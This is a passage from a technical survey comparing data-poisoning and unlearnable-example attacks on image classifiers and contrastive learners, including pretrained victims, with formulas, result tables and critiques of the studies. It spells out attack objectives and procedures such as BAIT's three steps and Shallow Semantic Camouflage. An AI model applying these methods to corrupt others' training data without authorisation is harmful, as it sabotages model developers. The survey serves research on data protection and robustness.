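Zhu and colleagues instead propose the mutual information between the features of a clean picture, $g(X)$, and those of its poisoned version, $g(X')$. This is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If it is low, what a network learns from one should be of little use for the other.

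Mutual information is hard to estimate for long feature vectors, so they first projected the features onto single random directions. Their estimate was 0.712 for clean data, 0.675 with random noise, and between 0.562 and 0.640 for eight existing attacks. Three other estimators gave different values but a similar trend. The rank correlation between the fall in mutual information and the fall in accuracy was 0.78.

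That correlation includes random noise, which has almost no effect, and the team's own attack, which they designed to lower mutual information. Among the eight existing attacks alone, the rank correlation calculated from their figures is about 0.57. Autoregressive noise, for example, lowers mutual information the most of the eight but is only the fifth most damaging.

Their experiments with a penalty on mutual information are more persuasive. Adding the penalty to error-minimizing noise lowered the estimated mutual information from 0.640 to 0.534 and the victim's accuracy from 24.17% to 15.62%. Adding it to adversarial poisoning lowered accuracy from 11.21% to 10.01%, which is no better than guessing.

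According to a theorem, packing the poisoned features of each class more tightly lowers an upper bound on the mutual information if those features roughly follow a Gaussian distribution. The attack therefore makes features within a class as similar as possible, which requires labels. But a good classifier trained on clean data also packs each class tightly, so tight packing alone cannot explain why the attack works.

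An attack can also do damage with almost no loss of mutual information, as the two-coordinate example shows. The poisoned score equals the clean score plus or minus 25, and the sign of the poisoned score almost always reveals whether 25 was added or subtracted. The clean score can therefore almost always be recovered, yet accuracy falls to 57.8%. Strong attacks on deep networks may still commonly lower mutual information. Zhu and colleagues tested only victims who train with labels, so the role of mutual information in contrastive learning remains open.

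### Which distributions resist poisoning

Some data are naturally harder to poison. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves when this is so for a linear classifier. The attacker can add a small share of points and choose the position and label of each, but cannot alter existing data.

They solve a one-dimensional case exactly, assuming that the classifier can change only its threshold and which side it calls positive. Two equally common classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the attacker can place points anywhere between $-u$ and $u$. The best attack puts every point at $-u$ or $u$ with the wrong label. If $u$ and the number of points are large enough, the classifier swaps the labels of the two sides. With means of −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 1, this raises its error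 from 15.9% to 84.1%. Otherwise, the points only shift the threshold, and a shift of 0.5 would raise the error to 18.8%.

Both outcomes are harder to cause when the classes are well separated or when $u$ is smaller. Similarly, k-means is safer when the attacker cannot place points far away.

For general data they prove an upper limit. Let $h_c$ be the classifier that the victim would learn from clean data, $L(h_c)$ its average loss, and $\epsilon$ here the number of added points as a share of the clean ones. Let Size be the width of the region open to the attacker, measured along the direction that the classifier uses. For the hinge loss, a common choice for linear classifiers, the poisoned classifier's error is at most

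$$L(h_c)+\epsilon\,(1+\text{Size}).$$

With a clean loss of 0.05, 3% added points and a width of 4, the error cannot exceed 20%. With a width of 40, the limit is above 100%, so it doesn't constrain the error.

Suya and colleagues compared these quantities with the damage from the best known attacks on real datasets, with the attacker adding 3% of points in each case. The table gives results for a linear support vector machine. It shows the distance between the class means relative to the spread within the classes and relative to Size.

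| Data | Error before attack | Increase in error | Distance / spread | Distance / Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Census records (Adult) | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron emails, spam or not | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The original error is a poor predictor of the increase under attack. The classifier for the census records makes many mistakes before the attack but few new ones under it. For that dataset, the two ratios explain the increase only when calculated, as in the table, from the points that the classifier originally got right. Suya and colleagues present the pattern as a correlation, though in a preliminary test on two digits, changing one factor at a time did change the vulnerability. Better features from a model trained on clean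 data also made the classes harder to poison.

Tight, widely separated groups probably limit the damage an attacker can do in unlabelled learning too. This agrees with the two-coordinate example, where clearer content reduced the damage. However, the proofs do not apply to unlabelled learning, because they depend on wrong labels, which a label-free attacker doesn't have, and on a small number of added points, whereas most unlearnable examples change every picture slightly.

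A more basic difference is that Suya and colleagues take the features as fixed, whereas an attack on contrastive learning changes the encoder, and with it the distance between the groups and the spread of each group. A deep network can also turn noise that is small in pixel space, limited to 8/255 per pixel, into a large shift in feature space. Zhu and colleagues say this is why shallow networks suffer less from such noise.

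The results for Contrastive Poisoning don't show a simple relationship with the difficulty of the data either. SimCLR's clean accuracy is similar on CIFAR-100 and the 100-class ImageNet subset, but the attack removed 69% of that accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 30% on the ImageNet subset.

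## Comparison with poisoning that uses labels

An attacker who has labels can tie the noise to the classes, which gives an ordinary classifier a shortcut, while an attacker without labels has to tie it to something else, such as the individual picture. This difference largely determines which victims the noise harms.

In *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*, Liu, Backes and Zhang (2023) retested several attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and a separate pattern for each picture. The table gives clean test accuracy in per cent. Supervised contrastive learning crops and recolours pictures as SimCLR does, but it uses labels to pull together the features of all pictures in a class.

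| Noise | Attacker needs labels | Ordinary classifier | Supervised contrastive | SimCLR | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.6 | 94.8 | 91.2 | 92.0 |
| Error-minimizing | Yes | 18.5 | 89.0 | 88.8 | 89.3 |
| Adversarial poisoning | Yes | 6.9 | 60.6 | 75.3 | 76.7 |
| Contrastive Poisoning, made on SimCLR | No | 93.8 | 94.2 | 38.7 | 87.3 |
| Contrastive Poisoning, made on BYOL | No | 93.7 | 94.1 | 47.2 | 53.8 |

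Label-based noise greatly reduces the accuracy of an ordinary classifier but affects SimCLR and BYOL much less. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* reports that error-minimizing noise cut a classifier's accuracy from 93.8% to 14.7% but lowered SimCLR's by only 0.2 percentage points. SimSiam, which, like BYOL, uses no negative pairs, was slightly more accurate with the noise (91.4%) than without it (90.6%).

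Contrastive learning could resist error-minimizing noise because it ignores labels, or because its heavy augmentations destroy the noise. Supervised contrastive learning helps separate these explanations because it uses both labels and heavy augmentations. It still reached 89.0% on pictures with this noise, so the augmentations probably explain most of the resistance.

Sample-wise Contrastive Poisoning lowers an ordinary classifier's accuracy by less than one percentage point. The noise differs from picture to picture and is unrelated to the class, so learning it doesn't help a classifier predict the class. He and colleagues found that class-wise Contrastive Poisoning cut a classifier's accuracy to between 10.0% and 10.2%, whichever contrastive method the attacker had used to make it. They conclude that a victim cannot escape by labelling the pictures and training a classifier, but that holds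 only for the class-wise version, which an attacker cannot make without labels.

Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack*, report a larger effect of Contrastive Poisoning on classifiers. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 77.7% to 57.5%. Generating the noise took so long that they did it for only a fifth of the images, and the smaller dataset probably explains part of the drop.

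On CIFAR-10, a scraper who suspects error-minimizing noise can switch to contrastive learning, and a scraper who suspects sample-wise Contrastive Poisoning can label the images and train a classifier.

### Adversarial poisoning and the choice of probe

Adversarial poisoning is a partial exception, because it uses labels but also harms contrastive learning. The attacker first trains a classifier $f^*$ on clean labelled pictures, then changes each picture until $f^*$ assigns it to a wrong class:

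$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SL}}\big(f^*(x+\delta(x,y)),\,y+K\big)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

Here $y+K$ is the class $K$ places after $y$ in the list of classes, wrapping around at the end. This is the targeted version. In the untargeted version, the attacker raises the classifier's loss on the correct label.

SimCLR kept 81.5% accuracy when He and colleagues tested it with a clean probe. When Wang and colleagues tested it with a poisoned probe, it kept only 48.4% under the targeted attack and 41.5% under the untargeted one. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues fitted both kinds of probe to the same encoders. The clean probe recovered accuracy after adversarial poisoning and the other attacks built on supervised training, but made little difference after Contrastive Poisoning.

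The choice of probe changes the ranking of the attacks. With a clean probe, Contrastive Poisoning beats adversarial poisoning by 37 points. With a poisoned probe, it beats untargeted adversarial poisoning by only 3 points and loses narrowly to SEP, which leaves SimCLR at 37.3% accuracy. SEP is a refinement of adversarial poisoning that uses several saved copies of the classifier.

But the probe may not explain the whole disagreement. Liu and colleagues also assume that the victim has only poisoned data, yet they report 75.3% for targeted adversarial poisoning, 27 points more than Wang and colleagues. On CIFAR-100 the two teams nearly agree, at 26.2% and 25.6%. Both trained SimCLR for 1,000 passes with a ResNet-18, so the difference may come from the noise, for example from which wrong class each team chose. The teams could test this by training on each other's altered pictures.

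Which probe is appropriate depends on whether clean data is available to fit the classifier. Wang and colleagues argue that a scraper has no clean pictures if the owner treats everything before publishing it. This is reasonable for a face recognition company that wants to identify particular people. It is less convincing for common objects such as dogs, since a scraper can find clean photographs elsewhere and needs few of them to fit a linear classifier. He and colleagues' test is closer to the case of a company that trains one feature extractor for many customers, because the customers will fit classifiers to their own clean data.

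### Adding class structure to contrastive noise

*Transferable Unlearnable Examples* proposes an attack of the same name, TUE, which combines contrastive noise with a shortcut for classifiers. Let $c_k$ be the average noise pattern in class $k$, $n_k$ the number of pictures in that class and $M$ the number of classes. The attacker measures how spread out the patterns in each class are, and compares this with the distance between classes:

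$$\sigma_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}\lVert\delta_i-c_k\rVert,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}}=\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{k\ne l}\frac{\sigma_k+\sigma_l}{\lVert c_k-c_l\rVert}.$$

If the patterns in two classes lie on average 1 from their centres and the centres are 4 apart, the ratio is 0.5. Moving the centres 10 apart lowers it to 0.2. A low value means tight, distant groups of noise, which a linear classifier can usually tell apart. The attacker alternates between training an encoder and adjusting the noise, as in Contrastive Poisoning, but the noise now has to minimize

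$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the added term. The added term needs labels.

On CIFAR-10, TUE made with SimCLR reduced a classifier's accuracy to 10.7% and SimCLR's to 52.4%. In the same tests, Contrastive Poisoning left the classifier at 92.9% and reduced SimCLR to 47.8%. TUE's extra term therefore weakened the attack on SimCLR by about 5 points. It weakened the attack on MoCo by 19 points, raising the victim's accuracy from 44.2% to 63.4%. In all these tests the victim used the same contrastive method as the attacker. When Wang and colleagues changed the victim's method, noise made with SimCLR left BYOL at 79.5%.

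Since $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}}$ does not depend on the pictures, the attacker can move the noise to other pictures. Shuffling error-minimizing noise among pictures of the same class raised a classifier's accuracy from 15.9% to 30.7%, while shuffling TUE noise left it near 10%. Noise made for CIFAR-10 also worked on photographs of house numbers, where TUE held accuracy to 9.8% and error-minimizing noise held it to 27.6%. An owner could reuse one set of noise patterns for new pictures, though these tests covered only victims who train with labels.

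### Adding contrastive augmentations to label-based noise

Wang and colleagues instead started with label-based noise, which they designed using SimCLR's heavy augmentations. AUE is the error-minimizing version, and AAP is the adversarial version. SimCLR's accuracy fell to 52.4% with AUE, 39.1% with targeted AAP and 32.3% with untargeted AAP.

To explain why a classifier can stand in for a contrastive encoder, they analyse a simplified case with as many features as classes. Let $n$ be this number, $g$ the feature extractor, and $E$ the classifier's mean squared error on heavily augmented pictures. For a share of at least $1-2\sqrt{E}$ of all pairs of views, both outputs lie within $\sqrt{n\sqrt{E}}$ of the correct answer, and so within twice that distance of each other. If the classifier's final layer stretches every vector by a factor of at least $s$, the features of the two views $v_1$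 and $v_2$ satisfy

$$\lVert g(v_1)-g(v_2)\rVert<\frac{2\sqrt{n\sqrt{E}}}{s}.$$

With $n=10$, $s=1$ and $E=0.000001$, the features are less than 0.2 apart for at least 99.8% of pairs. Training the classifier therefore also improves alignment. Real networks usually have far more features than classes, so two views can differ in directions that the final layer ignores. The proof is therefore only a guide to what happens in practice.

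The most useful augmentation differs between the attacks. When Wang and colleagues used mild augmentations throughout, SimCLR reached 83.5% accuracy under AUE. Strengthening only the greyscale conversion lowered this to 58.7%, while strengthening only the crops raised it to 88.7%. For targeted AAP, stronger crops lowered accuracy from 52.3% to 44.9%, and stronger greyscale conversion had little effect.

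Stopping training early doesn't seem to help the victim much. Both the classifier and SimCLR were slightly usable after the first few passes through the data, then quickly got worse, though SimCLR later recovered a little. A probe trained on clean labelled pictures is a more serious problem for the attacker, because AUE and AAP are both weaker against one. The two attacks stop both kinds of training most reliably when the victim has no such pictures.

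### Worst-case accuracy

A scraper can try several training methods and keep the best model. Wang and colleagues therefore judge an attack by the highest accuracy that a victim reaches with any of the tested methods. The attacker wants to solve

$$\min_{\delta}\;\max_{k}\;\text{Acc}_k(\delta),$$

where $\text{Acc}_k(\delta)$ is clean test accuracy after training on the altered pictures with method $k$. By this measure, noise that ruins four methods and spares a fifth is a failure.

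Liu and colleagues use the same measure for their own attack, Transferable Poisoning (TP). TP trains a single network, alternating between a classifier's loss and the alignment and uniformity losses, and adjusts the noise to lower each loss in turn. Both teams tested an ordinary classifier, SimCLR, MoCo, BYOL and SimSiam, and Liu and colleagues also tested supervised contrastive learning. The table gives the worst case for the attacker, in per cent.

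| Noise | CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5 | 94.8 | 77.4 | 75.6 |
| Contrastive Poisoning, made on SimCLR | 94.5 | 94.2 | 74.7 | 73.2 |
| Adversarial poisoning, targeted | 53.8 | 76.7 | 28.8 | 29.0 |
| TUE, made on SimCLR | 79.5 | 88.3 | 40.6 | 68.5 |
| TP | 61.8 | 41.7 | 27.0 | 16.5 |
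| AUE | 58.6 | 64.8 | 19.2 | 63.2 |
| AAP, targeted | 43.3 | 48.6 | 21.3 | 21.4 |
| AAP, untargeted | 35.5 | 54.5 | – | – |

Each team's attack performs best in that team's own tests. The results differ most for AUE on CIFAR-100, where Wang and colleagues report 13.6% for SimCLR and Liu and colleagues report 61.1%, almost as high as with clean pictures. The results for TP probably differ because the teams tested different versions. Wang and colleagues describe it as a mixture of contrastive noise and adversarial poisoning, whereas Liu and colleagues build both parts from error-minimizing noise. Most of the gap for untargeted AAP comes from supervised contrastive learning. Without that method, Liu and colleagues' worst case would be 41.6%. Targeted AAP gave the most consistent results of the attacks designed for both kinds of training.

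Wang and colleagues also report that Contrastive Poisoning made with BYOL reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier to 11.0% accuracy, but this looks like a result for class-wise noise, which uses labels. Liu and colleagues found 93.7% for the classifier, and Wang and colleagues' own result on CIFAR-100 shows almost no effect. If the 11.0% were a label-free result, the attack would have a worst case of 41.8%, better than AUE or targeted AAP.

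On the 100-class ImageNet subset, AUE held the accuracy of all five methods to 7.5% or less, compared with 77.8% for a classifier trained on clean pictures. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, AUE also lowered the accuracy of the semi-supervised method FixMatch from 95.7% to 30.0%, and targeted AAP lowered it to 18.7%.

In all of these worst cases, the attacker and victim used the same classes. When the labels differed in the tests of *Unlearnable Clusters*, label-based noise did little harm on most datasets. The victims in the worst cases also started from random weights. Li and colleagues found in *When Priors Backfire* that existing noise is less effective against pretrained networks, and *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) reports the same when the victim freezes a pretrained network's early layers.

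### Newer attacks that use labels

Zhu and colleagues call their attack on mutual information MI-UE. It reduced a ResNet-18 classifier's accuracy to 9.95% on CIFAR-10, 1.17% on CIFAR-100 and 1.03% on a 100-class ImageNet subset, about the same as guessing. A vision transformer did somewhat better, at 15.5% on CIFAR-10. Older noise was already almost as effective against the ResNet-18, with TUE reducing its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 11.3%. Attackers with labels therefore have little left to gain against an undefended classifier.

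Huang and colleagues aim at both kinds of training with Imperfect Restoration Poisoning (IRP). It uses filters, which replace each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it. The attacker blurs all pictures of a class with the same random filter, then fits a second filter to undo the blur:

$$\hat\alpha_c=\arg\min_{\alpha}\sum_{i,j}\big(y_{cij}-\alpha^{\top}\eta_{cij}\big)^2 .$$

Here $y_{cij}$ is pixel $j$ of original picture $i$ in class $c$, and $\eta_{cij}$ contains the blurred pixels around that pixel. The second filter cannot restore the pictures completely, and it leaves a pattern specific to the class. The pattern covers the whole picture, so it can survive cropping and recolouring.

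On CIFAR-10, IRP reduced a classifier's accuracy to 10.4% and SimCLR's to 43.2%. CUDA, an earlier attack that only blurs the images, reduced them to 21.9% and 66.6%. On the ImageNet subset, IRP reduced the accuracy of four contrastive methods to between 7.8% and 11.6%. Huang and colleagues report that IRP beats Contrastive Poisoning against SimCLR on CIFAR-10, based on their measurement of 73.1% for Contrastive Poisoning. Four other teams measured between 38.7% and 47.8% for that attack, so IRP's 43.2% gives it no clear lead.

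### Computing cost

Designing noise without labels saves the work of labelling but takes much more computing time. The table gives the hours needed to make noise for CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues used one RTX 3090 graphics processor and Liu and colleagues used an A100, so the columns are not directly comparable.

| Noise | Wang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | – | 0.2 |
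| Adversarial poisoning, targeted | – | 0.6 |
| AAP | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| AUE | 2.7 | – |
| TUE | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| TP | 16 | 15.6 |
| Contrastive Poisoning | 48 | 39.4 |

AUE was about 3 times as fast as TUE, 6 times as fast as TP and 18 times as fast as Contrastive Poisoning. A contrastive loss takes a lot of compute because it needs long training and large batches, typically at least 512 images. Classifiers can learn from smaller batches in far fewer passes. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, AUE took about 12 hours and AAP about 10 on a single A800 GPU.

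Adversarial poisoning can't always be done with less computation. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* cites earlier findings that 20 adjustment steps per picture, a common number for fooling a trained model, do not produce effective poison, while 250 steps do. MI-UE is easier to shorten. The full run takes about 3.6 hours, but half as many rounds still reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 10.3%, and a fifth as many reduced it to 15.4%.

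An attacker who has labels can make noise with much less computation. IRP only fits one small filter per class, and Yu and colleagues' separable patterns take seconds to generate. No comparably fast method exists for making sample-wise noise for contrastive learning. A single generator could spread the computation over all pictures, but training it also takes time.

### When some pictures stay clean

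Label-based and label-free poisoning both work best when the attacker alters every picture. Huang and colleagues altered 80% of CIFAR-10 with eight kinds of label-based noise, and classifiers trained on the mixtures scored between 85.7% and 88.1%. A classifier trained on only the clean 20% scored 77.4%, so adding the altered pictures raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points. But when sample-wise Contrastive Poisoning altered 80% of the pictures, SimCLR scored 6 points lower than when trained on the clean pictures alone.

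These tests used different training methods, but label-based noise also quickly loses its effect against SimCLR. Wang and colleagues' results for targeted AAP and AUE show that even a few clean pictures make a large difference.

| Share poisoned | AAP, targeted | AUE | Contrastive Poisoning, He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 39.1 | 52.4 | 44.9 |
| 95% | 76.8 | 69.7 | – |
| 90% | 82.1 | 74.5 | 59.1 |
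| 80% | 85.5 | 79.7 | 72.2 |

Leaving 2,500 of the 50,000 pictures clean almost doubled SimCLR's accuracy under targeted AAP. In this test the clean pictures can help the victim twice, first in training the encoder and then in fitting the probe. Contrastive Poisoning kept more of its effect even though He and colleagues fitted their probe entirely on clean pictures. On this evidence, label-free noise is the better choice for an attacker who cannot poison every picture and whose victim uses contrastive learning.

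### Visible patterns and noise budgets

Noise designed with labels often looks similar across a class, even when the attacker optimizes it separately for each picture. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* shows samples of error-minimizing noise and TUE noise with this similarity, while its samples of Contrastive Poisoning noise vary from picture to picture.

If all pictures in a class carry the same pattern, anyone with the labels can recover it by averaging them. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures per class. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and pixels vary by about 0.25, averaging shrinks the random variation to about 0.0035. The added pattern stays at its full strength of up to 0.031, about nine times as much, on top of a blurry average picture of the class. This is why Liu and colleagues tested only sample-wise noise, which differs in every picture and so is not revealed by averaging.

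How easily people can see the noise depends mainly on the budget, and studies with different budgets are not comparable. Most of the results in this comparison use 8/255, but *Unlearnable Clusters* allowed 16/255, which permits four times the squared change per pixel. Liu and colleagues varied the budget for TP and found that it greatly affects contrastive learning, while Zhu and colleagues found that it hardly matters for MI-UE.

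| Budget | TP, SimCLR victim | TP, worst case | MI-UE, ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 54.5 | 61.7 | 10.5 |
| 8/255 | 35.4 | 41.7 | 10.0 |
| 16/255 | 23.3 | 32.9 | 10.0 |

For SimCLR, raising the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers accuracy by 12 points with no change to the method. This drop is larger than the gap between many of the attacks compared here. A ranking that mixes the two budgets could therefore place an attack higher because its noise is more visible rather than because its design is better.

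IRP doesn't fit on this scale, because its filters have no fixed limit per pixel. Huang and colleagues measured its visibility with a structural similarity index, on which identical pictures score 1. IRP scored 0.775 on the ImageNet subset and CUDA scored 0.561. They describe the IRP pictures as visibly sharper, but they did not compare their quality with that of pictures altered by 8/255.

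## Training from a pretrained model or for a different task

Most victim networks in the experiments so far started from random weights. In practice, a developer with a modest dataset usually downloads a network already trained on a large collection such as ImageNet, replaces its final layer and continues training on the new data, which is called fine-tuning. Noise that ruins a network trained from scratch often does much less harm to a pretrained one.

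A variation on the earlier example with two coordinates suggests why. Let the content feature average $+c$ in one class and $-c$ in the other, and the noise feature $+n$ and $-n$. If the classifier's two weights start at zero, the first training step moves each weight in proportion to its feature's average. The noise then contributes this share of the average score on a poisoned picture:

$$\frac{n^2}{c^2+n^2}.$$

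An untrained network has no detector for a dog's ear, so the content signal is weak. With $c=1$ and $n=5$, the noise supplies 96% of the score. A pretrained network already has the detector and may barely respond to the noise. With $c=5$ and $n=1$, the noise supplies 4%. The network soon classifies most pictures correctly by their content, so little error remains to make it learn the noise. Error-minimizing noise works the same way with the roles reversed. The pretrained network's advantage may not last, though, because a classifier trained for long enough can still come to rely on a weak but very consistent signal.

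### Existing noise on pretrained networks

In *When Priors Backfire*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of ImageNet-pretrained networks on altered pictures. The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images, in per cent. The separable noise is Yu and colleagues' method, and GUE is a noise generator whose designers treat attacker and victim as players in a game. SVHN is the house-number dataset.

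| Noise | CIFAR-10, untrained | CIFAR-10, pretrained | CIFAR-100, pretrained | SVHN, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.10 | 55.73 | 90.96 |
| Error-minimizing | 16.42 | 61.82 | 55.53 | 37.55 |
| TUE | 10.67 | 82.72 | 55.20 | 41.15 |
| Separable | 13.54 | 54.20 | 36.98 | 38.91 |
| GUE | 13.25 | 23.17 | 54.09 | 39.68 |
| 14A | 41.34 | 65.70 | 33.67 | 81.47 |

On CIFAR-10, TUE reduces the accuracy of a network trained from scratch almost to chance, but it lowers a pretrained network's accuracy by only 1.4 points. Designing the noise on a pretrained surrogate made no difference (82.65%). GUE left a pretrained ResNet-50 with 71.42% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and hardly affected the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, so it is not a clear exception.

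Pretraining seems to help the victim most when the pretrained features suit the new images. A network probably learns little about digits from photographs of animals and objects, and when the victim had pretrained on such photographs, error-minimizing noise and TUE each lowered its accuracy on SVHN's digits by about 50 points. Likewise, under TUE, the victim's CIFAR-10 accuracy was 82.26% after pretraining on CIFAR-100 but 49.00% after pretraining on SVHN. The pattern doesn't always hold. With error-minimizing noise on CIFAR-100, the victim reached 62.57% after pretraining on SVHN but only 33.67% after pretraining on CIFAR-10.

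To check that the pretrained weights were responsible, Li and colleagues gradually replaced all the pretrained layers with random ones, and clean test accuracy fell as they did so. During training on pictures with error-minimizing noise, an untrained network's weights moved very little, while a pretrained network's moved about as far as they did on clean data. The pretrained network's training and test accuracy rose together, so it was learning what the pictures show.

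The set-up may exaggerate the effect. The pretrained ResNet-18 reached only 84.10% accuracy on clean pictures, about 10 points less than the same kind of network reaches from scratch in other studies. Li and colleagues used a low learning rate of 0.001, which keeps a network close to its starting point. A victim who used a higher learning rate might do better on clean data but also learn more of the noise.

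### Early layers as a filter

Victims often freeze part of a pretrained network and train the rest. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* reports that the choice of which part to freeze matters a great deal. The table gives clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18, whose layers form four blocks. NTGA is an attack based on the theory of very wide networks.

| Noise | Trained from scratch | Last two blocks frozen | First two blocks frozen |
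|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.40 | 93.42 | 90.54 |
| Error-minimizing | 18.47 | 43.15 | 64.93 |
| NTGA | 11.83 | 14.57 | 67.12 |
| Autoregressive | 13.91 | 12.41 | 79.27 |

Freezing the first two blocks lowers the victim's accuracy on clean pictures by about 3 points and recovers most of the accuracy that autoregressive noise would otherwise destroy. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the paper's main comparison, which also freezes early layers of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18, gives 64.05% accuracy for the same noise. The direction of the effect agrees with the results of Li and colleagues, who froze one block at a time and found that several kinds of noise became weaker when the block was early and stronger when it was late.

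*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* explains this by describing the early layers as filters. Most variation in natural photographs is at low spatial frequencies, meaning that brightness changes gradually over many pixels. The noise is relatively stronger at middle and high frequencies. For example, a filter that averages two neighbouring pixels turns changes of +8 and −8 into zero but leaves changes of +8 and +8 as they are. Pretrained layers are far more complicated, but if they respond mainly to patterns common in photographs, they will also weaken noise that lacks those patterns.

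The team measured how much the noise changes a layer's output $\Phi$, relative to the size of that output:

$$\frac{\lVert\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert\Phi(x)\rVert_2}.$$

In a network trained from scratch on poisoned images, this ratio grew from layer to layer. In a pretrained network with frozen early layers, it stayed small, and the cosine similarity between clean and poisoned features was above 0.98 in the first two blocks. The later layers could learn the noise, but very little of it reached them. Freezing the late blocks instead does not give this protection, because the early blocks can still learn to amplify the noise.

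The team also attached extra classifiers to the early layers during pretraining, which pushed those layers towards features that identify classes. The victim then reached 72.04% accuracy under error-minimizing noise, compared with 57.71% after ordinary pretraining on the same data. With the greatest weight on the extra classifiers, accuracy rose to 80.57%. But better early features would help the victim even if they filtered out no noise, and the comparison includes no victims trained on clean pictures. The test is therefore good evidence for the value of early features but weaker evidence for the frequency-based account. Noise confined to low frequencies would test that account more directly.

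A victim can also freeze the whole extractor and train only a final linear layer. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, found that error-minimizing noise was much less effective here, even when they designed it on the victim's own extractor. They also added poisoned pictures equal to 3% of the training set. When the pictures could look like anything, accuracy fell by 29.54 points on the dataset used for pretraining and by 39.35 points on a different one. When they had to resemble real photographs, the drops were only 2.50 and 4.40 points. Apparently few ordinary-looking pictures have features harmful enough to mislead the final layer.

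### Attacks designed for pretrained victims

An attacker rarely knows which pretrained weights the victim will download, but one who does can design noise for those weights. In the tests for *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, the best version of this noise held accuracy to 28% or less, whichever layers the victim trained. Against networks with other pretrained weights, however, accuracy was 45% or higher.

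Li and colleagues' own attack, BAIT, makes the noise strong enough to override content that a pretrained network already recognizes. Let $x_i$ be a picture from class $i$ with label $y_i$, and let $\delta_i$ be the noise for that class. For pairs of different classes $i$ and $j$, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SL}}(f_{\theta^*}(x_i+\delta_j),\,y_j)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta^*\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SL}}(f_{\theta}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i)\big].$$

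The procedure repeats three steps:

1. Copy the pretrained surrogate and train the copy briefly on pictures that carry their own class's noise and their correct labels.
2. Put another class's noise on each picture, such as truck noise on a dog, and adjust the noise until the copy is more inclined to answer "truck".
3. Train the surrogate itself on pictures with the revised noise of their own class.

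In step 2 the attacker first uses the wrong class that the surrogate ranks as most likely, then random wrong classes, and finally the least likely one. Using only the first stage reduced a pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 23.68%, and using all three reduced it to 14.40%. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 20.77%. In terms of the opening calculation, BAIT makes $n$ larger than $c$ even for a network with good features. Noise designed on CIFAR-10 also reduced accuracy on photographs of flowers to 24.91%, compared with 43.91% to 47.76% for five older methods.

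BAIT depends heavily on altering every picture. When a tenth of CIFAR-10 stayed clean, the pretrained victim reached 71.88% accuracy, compared with 67.57% when trained on the clean tenth alone. A pretrained network needs few clean examples, so an owner who controls most but not all of a dataset gains little from BAIT. BAIT is also of little use to a saboteur who wants to lower the network's original ImageNet accuracy, because fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 lowered it by about 55 points whether or not the pictures carried BAIT noise.

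Shallow Semantic Camouflage, the attack proposed in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, tries to get the noise past the early layers. While training the surrogate, the attacker minimizes

$$\sum_i\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SL}}\big(f(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\,\big\lVert \text{Gram}(g(x_i+\delta_i))-\text{Gram}(g_{\text{ref}}(x_i))\big\rVert_F^2\Big].$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the noise for picture $i$, $g$ stands for the surrogate's early layers and $g_{\text{ref}}$ for those of a frozen pretrained network. A Gram matrix measures how strongly each pair of channels in a layer responds together. The second term keeps the early layers' response to altered pictures close to the pretrained network's response to clean ones. When the attacker then adjusts the noise to lower the classification loss, the noise has to act on the later layers.

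With ImageNet weights and frozen early layers, this attack reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 32.96%, compared with 46.88% for the best of seven other methods. With the strongest form of the special pretraining, accuracy rose to 55.29%. The two new attacks have not been compared directly. Accuracy was lower under BAIT, but Li and colleagues trained all layers in their main experiments, which is easier for an attacker than when early layers are frozen.

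### Label-free noise against pretrained victims

Both attacks need class labels. The label $y$ appears in both formulas, and BAIT also groups its noise by class. Zhao and colleagues name pretrained knowledge as a main obstacle to protecting data from vision-language models. Their method also needs labels, in the form of the intended answer to each question.

*Unlearnable Clusters* (UC) has no confirmed test on a pretrained victim model. The classifiers in its main experiments started from random weights. Its tests on Azure and PaddlePaddle may have used pretrained networks, but the UC team could not tell. Neither *When Priors Backfire* nor *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* includes UC in its comparisons.

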